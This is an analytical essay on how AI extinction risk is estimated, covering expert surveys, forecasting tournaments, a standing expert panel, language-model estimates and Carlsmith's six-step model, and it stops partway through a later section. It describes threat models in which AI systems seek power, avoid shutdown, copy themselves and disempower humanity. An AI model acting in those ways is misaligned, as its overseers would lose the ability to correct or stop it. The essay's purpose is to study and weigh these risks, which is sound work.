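Researchers who build AI systems may know little about what could go wrong with them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues instead recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. The study used the Delphi method, as Japan's technology surveys do. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts assessed 24 risks, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers.

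For each risk, each expert divided 100% probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. If companies and governments carried on as before, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest average, 21.5%, and false information had 12.8%. The experts thought that practical, cost-effective precautions would lower the figure for dangerous capabilities to 12%, but even with precautions their average for every risk was at least 5%.

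These aren't estimates of existential catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, and a million deaths is far below the 10% of humanity that forecasting studies use to define a global catastrophe. The format may also have raised the figures. An expert who split the points evenly because they had no idea how severe the harm would be would give "catastrophic" 20%, close to the highest averages in the study.

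Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 figures into one overall probability. If each of 18 independent risks had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. But these risks overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and one failure could cause several of the harms at once. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that each person rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most.

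Selection is stronger still among people who have made existential risk their career. Before a February 2026 meeting of leaders in that field, 59 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nobody answered below 5%, and nine answered 70% or more. They also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, and not necessarily bad. Another wouldn't count disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

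Specialists may give higher figures because they understand the danger better. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how well 111 AI experts knew the ideas behind the warnings. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Field found that beliefs fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and the other viewing it as an agent that will develop drives of its own, including self-preservation.

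Field thinks better explanations of the basic concepts would help. They might, but concern can also lead to knowledge, because people read about a danger once it has begun to worry them. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a fellowship in AI safety. The same ambiguity affects the 2023 survey, in which participants who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9%, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%.

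The two camps in Field's survey disagreed less about what to do. While 43% of experts agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least one expert in five must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Most interviewees expected coding assistants to develop into systems that run whole research projects. They disagreed about what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than people at the leading companies. Seventeen expected developers or governments to increasingly keep such systems for their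 own use, partly because selling access would help competitors.

Field and colleagues report that 20 of the 25 people they interviewed named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. But they invited 182 people, and found some by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement". The count also depends on how one classifies a long conversation. The researchers used the language model Claude to help sort the transcripts for their charts. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), one of these charts shows that 14 of the 25 ranked automated research as a serious or primary risk.

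### One lecture at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard presenting the case that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the physicist Greg Kestin raised objections in a discussion afterward. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

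The rise in the median looks large because people chose from seven ranges rather than giving a number. Kestin and Soares represented each range by its midpoint, so the median couldn't rise from 50% (for "40–60%") without reaching 70% (for "60–80%"). The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

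Even before the talk, the median was ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023. Kestin and Soares had adapted the researchers' direct question, but they asked people to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the estimate is conditional on governments doing very little. People may also have taken the answer ranges as a guide to what was reasonable. Five of the seven ranges lay above 20%, and someone who put the risk at one in a million had to choose the same range as someone who put it at 4%.

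The audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a survey before the talk, 93% of them agreed with a statement, first published in 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed.

| Group giving a probability of extinction or disempowerment | People | Median | Mean |
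|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Leaders in existential risk, 2026 (by 2100) | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience before the talk (Kestin and Soares) | 89 | 50% | 50.5% |
| Harvard audience after the talk (Kestin and Soares) | 89 | 70% | 56.9% |

The median can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more depending on who is asked. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who have a proven record on short-run questions, gave a lower median probability of extinction than any of these.

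### When language models agree

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the direct question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the models' answers was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers' answers. Models released since March 2026 agreed with each other more closely than older ones did.

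Agreement among language models is weak evidence that their answers are right, because the models learn from much the same text, which may well include the results of the 2023 survey. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk concludes that the answers probably repeat what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models, and that they may give users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

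A standard formula shows how quickly shared sources reduce the value of numbers. If N estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, 241 models are worth about two. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring errors requires knowing the right answer, and close agreement doesn't reveal whether the models are all right or all wrong together.

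Researchers also learn from one another, so their judgements aren't independent. If the correlation among the 1,321 researchers' judgements were only 0.1, their average would be about as reliable as the average of ten independent judgements. Averaging works well when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, because the high and low guesses offset each other. But it can't remove a mistake that most of the crowd shares, such as a belief picked up from a famous book or survey. If researchers begin asking chatbots about extinction before they fill in questionnaires, their answers will partly repeat the results of earlier surveys.

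More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk suggests that capable models may have some information about their own abilities, but the study can't distinguish this from differences in training. One test would be to train a model without published estimates and see whether it still answers 10%.

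### Opinions about risk and opinions about policy

Surveys can settle arguments about what experts believe. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 58% of participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if the researchers who didn't reply were only half as likely to hold this view, about a third of everyone invited would hold it. It is therefore probably wrong to say either that only a fringe of researchers takes extinction seriously or that most of them expect it. The survey doesn't show how likely extinction is.

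Researchers' opinions can also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. According to *Comprehension Audits*, Anthropic reported by August 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of the company's research and development work. Answers from 2023 are a poor guide to what researchers think after such a change.

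In 2023, 35% of participants said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions differ, so the two results don't measure a trend. Public opinion leans the same way, with 64% of Americans in an October poll saying AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

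In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Because a petition includes only people who agree with it, it doesn't measure what share of employees agree.

A government considering a slowdown needs to know how much support the policy would have, but it can't infer a probability of catastrophe from that support. One researcher might favour a slowdown because they consider even a 1% risk of extinction intolerable. Another might put the risk at 20% but oppose a slowdown because they expect less careful developers to take the lead.

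## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

A survey gives people little reason to be accurate, because nobody will check their answers. Forecasting tournaments pay for good forecasts and give participants time to argue and reconsider. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, held the largest tournament so far on threats to humanity. Since 2025 the institute has also regularly asked a standing panel of experts about AI.

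### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote a summary with the institute, counts 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. In the first of four stages, participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Superforecasters then discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. In the third stage, the organisers put members of both groups into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team read another team's arguments. Participants could earn money for accuracy and for written reasons that persuaded others.

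Nobody can reward the accuracy of a forecast about 2100 until then, so the institute also tested reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability of extinction and predicted the median answer of other participants, which the organisers could check immediately. The method assumes that other skilled people are trying to work out the truth from the same evidence, so the best way to predict their answer is to do the same.

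That assumption can fail. Someone who has good private evidence for a probability of 20%, but expects everyone else to say 1%, will score best by predicting 1%. If the whole group shares a bias, a forecaster who notices it scores higher by copying it than by correcting it.

The participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This supports the low estimates only if people who predict opinions well also predict events well. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own view was close to the median could have done well without special insight.

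The overall medians in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median probability by 2100 | Experts on the subject | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
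| Extinction by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was seven to eight times the superforecasters', both for AI and for nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Knowledge of AI therefore can't fully explain the gap, and some people may find any catastrophe easier to believe in than others do.

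Selection may also have affected the results. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to the idea that the world could end.

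Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. One participant remembered being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous users and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

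In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people eight weeks to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts, recruited through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked for 31.

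The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the other group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These changes were small and owed little to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

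The institute defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This excludes futures in which people survive but never regain control. One reader, whose views were similar to those of the concerned group, thought extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction, so a broader definition might have widened the gap.

Participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of opponents were 22.7 percentage points apart. The institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to narrow this gap by about 5%, to 21.48 points.

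The rules of probability help explain why the reduction is so small. A person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. In one of the institute's examples, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and gives an event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, which equals the original 25%.

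Suppose two people agree on how likely the event is. Neither expects their own estimate to move on average, so they can't expect the gap between them to shrink either. They can expect an answer to bring them closer only if they disagree beforehand about what it will be. But in the 2022 tournament, the participants who were most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run questions.

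The two groups disagreed about what would happen later. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities, 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics, to a wider set of terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being.

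The two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group looked to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Events before 2030 may do little to show which reference class is right. Many sceptics still found their own estimates alarming. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance.

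### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants gave to four AI results. Three are scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

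| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, the superforecasters especially. All four results reflect the same general improvement in language models. Counted as a single event, they favour the experts by a factor of only about three. Multiplying the probabilities in each column would raise that factor to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better, but this is valid only if the four results are independent.

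The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there it made their forecasts worse. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Perhaps the experts simply expected more change in their own fields, and AI was a field that changed a lot.

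Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's and may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

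The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates deserve more trust. It found no significant correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of any long-run risk. It could have missed a weak correlation, because luck strongly affects a score based on 38 questions. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variance in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, about the smallest that a sample of 169 can reliably distinguish from zero. For now, short-run accuracy can't be used to choose between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

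More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### A standing panel

The institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half, so the panel would still be very unsure even if its members agreed on everything.

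Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists about disasters and had them imagine two versions of 2030. In the slow version, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid version, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The figures below come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
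|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

"Global catastrophe" means the same here as in the 2022 tournament. Humanity could recover from many such disasters, so the 10% isn't an estimate of existential catastrophe. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62%.

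The panel also considered whether AI might weaken democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. When the institute specified no pace of progress, the median expert expected about two in 2040 as well. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join China and Russia, and a 5% chance that at least three would. These answers don't show how much difference AI makes, because the first is a middle estimate and the second gives the chances of higher numbers. The same person could give a middle estimate of two, with or without rapid progress, and still see a 25% chance of four or more.

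The cybercrime forecasts are easier to check because the FBI publishes losses every year. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. If that growth continued, losses would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above even the panel's median forecast for rapid progress. The trend covers only three years and may not last. But individual forecasters failed to beat simple trend extrapolations in the 2022 tournament, so the panel's forecast may well be too low.

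Half the panel's experts gave at least a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, though many people would say it fulfilled the spirit of the forecast.

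### How likely is rapid progress?

Calculating an overall probability of catastrophe from these forecasts also requires the probability of each scenario. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues initially reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. But the institute had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030.

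Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. The expert expects 90% of panelists to call progress rapid if it is, and 15% to call it rapid if it isn't. The expected share is then 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15, or 22.5%, more than twice the 10% chance the expert gives rapid progress. An expert could even be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of panelists to call it rapid.

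Readers on an online forum noticed the mistake, and the institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute worded the question this way so that it could score the answers in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress has been. That is a good reason, but at least one participant admitted having answered the simpler question of how probable the scenario is, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

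The error has a limited effect on the estimated risk of catastrophe. Suppose the 23% and the 28% that experts gave for the slow scenario were both probabilities, and the remaining 49% went to moderate progress. If the risk under moderate progress lies between the slow and rapid figures, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. Any other weights would still give a result between 2% and 10%. This is only a rough guide, because it treats group medians as if they were one person's beliefs.

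In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the institute asked directly when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a system on sale that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than nine out of ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

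The median date of 2050 is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100. An expert who held both median views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The date by which that expert would give AGI a 50% chance would be several years later.

Panelists also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, as they had nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology as important as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 3 hours and 24 minutes. On 8 May, while panelists were still answering, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

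### A forecast that came true early

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts about them from 277 experts, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and a quarter gave 30% or less.

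Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026. A proof made with AI followed in November for another of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

The median forecast of 60% has a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But the date was much more surprising than the result. Spreading the 60% evenly over the years to the end of 2040 would have put the chance of success in the first year at about 4%. Todd, a panel member, had given only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. In a survey from December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers had forecast an even later solution, with a median date of about 2054.

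Events given a 4% chance sometimes happen, so one early success would prove little, but other forecasts erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

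Todd reviewed forecasts made since early 2025 and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI's progress the most. Experts had done somewhat better, while the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Most forecasters had expected little effect on total output and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right, so a forecaster can misjudge AI's capabilities and still be right about its consequences so far.

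Faster progress is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight, but the effect of doing so is limited, because the panel's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The risk estimates of the two groups in the 2023 project differed by a factor of about 170, although the groups almost agreed on how likely powerful AI was by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about questions that better forecasts of test scores would not settle: whether such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for them to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

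### How accuracy declines over decades

Long-range forecasts rarely get scored, because few researchers wait long enough. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists to estimate which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) compared the answers with what had happened by 2022.

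| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Lower scores are better. The base-rate rows show the score from giving every country the same probability, equal to the true frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. Nuclear specialists beat this benchmark comfortably even at 25 years. On average they gave a 72% chance to the tests that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Border specialists did no better than other people, and errors in forecasts about borders grew 2.5 times as fast.

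Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the causes of nuclear proliferation are better understood. A country needs a weapons programme, a reason to feel threatened and a way to resist outside pressure, and specialists can track all three. They also extended the curves beyond 25 years. They project that after about 50 years, forecasts about borders become no better than always saying 50%, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts remain better even after a century. Always saying 50% is a low standard, however, since it scores 0.25 and forecasting the base rate did far better at 25 years.

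The study was also small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was calm. They regard the results as evidence that long-range forecasting skill is possible, but not that it is common.

Their questions about nuclear war are closer to the problem of superintelligence. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, they would have scored worse. The outcome doesn't show that either group was right, because even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been about a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear attack. For a century ahead the groups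 gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so the specialists' better record doesn't help in choosing between the two forecasts.

Forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. A constant risk of 1% a year compounds to 63% over a century (1 − 0.99^100). The AI panel's median estimates under rapid progress imply a risk of catastrophe of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. The panelists may believe people will learn to manage the danger, or they may also have raised their estimates too little for the longer period.

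*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project. Its technical predictions, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, mostly came true, but most of its political and cultural predictions didn't. Nardo expects politics and economics to increasingly influence how AI turns out, which would make good technical forecasters less useful for predicting its consequences.

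AI may extend the forecasting record. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. That already counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events. An AI forecaster can also answer the thousand or more questions needed to test whether it exaggerates rare risks. But Alexander adds that nobody yet knows how its skill declines on less ordinary questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another.

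People have shown skill at forecasting ordinary questions a few years ahead and, in one small study, a slow-moving subject 25 years ahead. A government could reasonably plan around the panel's cybercrime forecasts and correct them every year. It has no comparable reason to trust either 3% or 0.38% as the chance of extinction by AI, however skilled the forecasters are at other things.

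## Models that split the outcome into steps

Readers can't tell from an estimate of 3% or 0.38% why a forecaster chose it. Two people with those estimates might disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, whether it will seek control, or whether anyone could stop it. Some researchers therefore split the catastrophe into steps and estimate a probability for each. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody has a theory from which to deduce these probabilities, and nearly all of them are judgements. But critics can dispute the judgement behind each step more easily than they can dispute a single total.

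The total comes from the chain rule of probability. For three events,

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A traveller who has an 80% chance of catching a train, and a 90% chance of making the connection after catching it, has a 72% chance of making both. The 90% applies only if the traveller catches the first train. Similarly, each probability in a longer chain has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened.

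### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built the best-known model of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Its last step is an existential catastrophe by 2070. The AI systems in it can fall short of superintelligence, but they make plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy.

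| Step, given the earlier ones | Odds halved | Carlsmith | Odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 48% | 65% | 79% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 48% | 65% | 79% |
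| 5. They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| All six | 0.9% | 5.1% | 17.6% |

Carlsmith gave step three only 40%, partly because testing should expose many dangerous systems before anyone uses them. He gave step four more because, if step three holds, careless developers will probably go ahead and put pressure on the others. He went back down to 40% for step five because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is terrible but far short of ending human control.

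The outer columns test how much the total depends on the exact figures. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Doubling those odds gives 8 to 1, or 89%. Few people could say whether 40% or 57% is the better figure for step three, but changes of this size at every step move the total by a factor of 20. Carlsmith's low and high figures gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and even the central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly "depending on my mood".

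In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that the total had risen above 10%, but gave no new figures for the steps. Small changes to each step are enough to raise the total that far. Raising the odds at every step by 40%, which turns 65% into 72% and 40% into 48%, brings it to 10%.

### Objections to long chains

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that people who have read about overconfidence are prone to it because they hesitate to give a step a probability as high as 90%. Prediction markets implied a probability that high in late March 2016, when they gave Trump about a 75% chance of the nomination. That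 implies something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. A person who never goes above 80% for a step can't get a total above about 26% from six steps or 11% from ten, however strong the evidence.

People also find it hard to assume the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. The chance of six heads in a row is 50%, because after the first head the rest are certain. Someone who forgot this and multiplied six 50% chances together would get 1.6%. Steps four and five of Carlsmith's chain may be linked in a similar way. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, the warnings have failed and the precautions haven't worked, so people in that world are probably worse than average at keeping control. Carlsmith took this into account, but nobody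 can check whether he allowed for it fully in his 40% estimate.

Kaufman (2016) defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Kaufman had used a chain to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. He wanted it to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up, so he wasn't adding steps to get a low answer. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, though an honest person can still be too cautious about giving high probabilities. Listing the steps also makes people think about what has to go right, and Carlsmith adds that a direct guess at the total can hide how many things must happen. As a check, Carlsmith tried a chain of three steps. At 65%, 35% and 20%, it also gave about 5%, but Carlsmith had got used to thinking in six steps by then and didn't consider it much of a test.

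The chain rule is a theorem, so any error must be in the probabilities people put into it. One way to look for such errors is to consider the chance of avoiding catastrophe instead. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about Carlsmith's work, pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and found that far too confident. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that Carlsmith should have considered how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how they might fail to avoid one.

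A chain of steps leading to survival might require researchers to find a reliable way to control powerful systems, every leading developer to use it, governments to stop careless groups from building powerful systems of their own, and the method to keep working as the systems improve. At 80% for each step, the chance of success is 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of catastrophe. The person who never goes above 80% would therefore find catastrophe unlikely with Carlsmith's chain and likely with this one. Carlsmith also restated his six steps in positive terms, but in that version any one piece of good news is enough for safety. It gives a 95% chance of safety by construction, so it tests only the effect of the wording.

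Both chains leave out routes, one to survival and the other to catastrophe. People could survive without a reliable method of control if powerful systems turned out to be harmless, so 59% is too high for anyone who takes that possibility seriously. A catastrophe could also happen without all of Carlsmith's steps, for instance if scientists built a dangerous system out of curiosity, with no strong incentive. Carlsmith calls the 5% a lower bound for this reason and would add a percentage point or two. Even the adjusted figure excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power for themselves.

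### Averaging over uncertain steps

Carlsmith used one estimate for each step, but people's estimates for the same step can differ by a factor of ten or more. In 2022 a health economist tried to account for these differences in an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund. The Future Fund, a grant-maker, put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if advanced AI is built. The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%.

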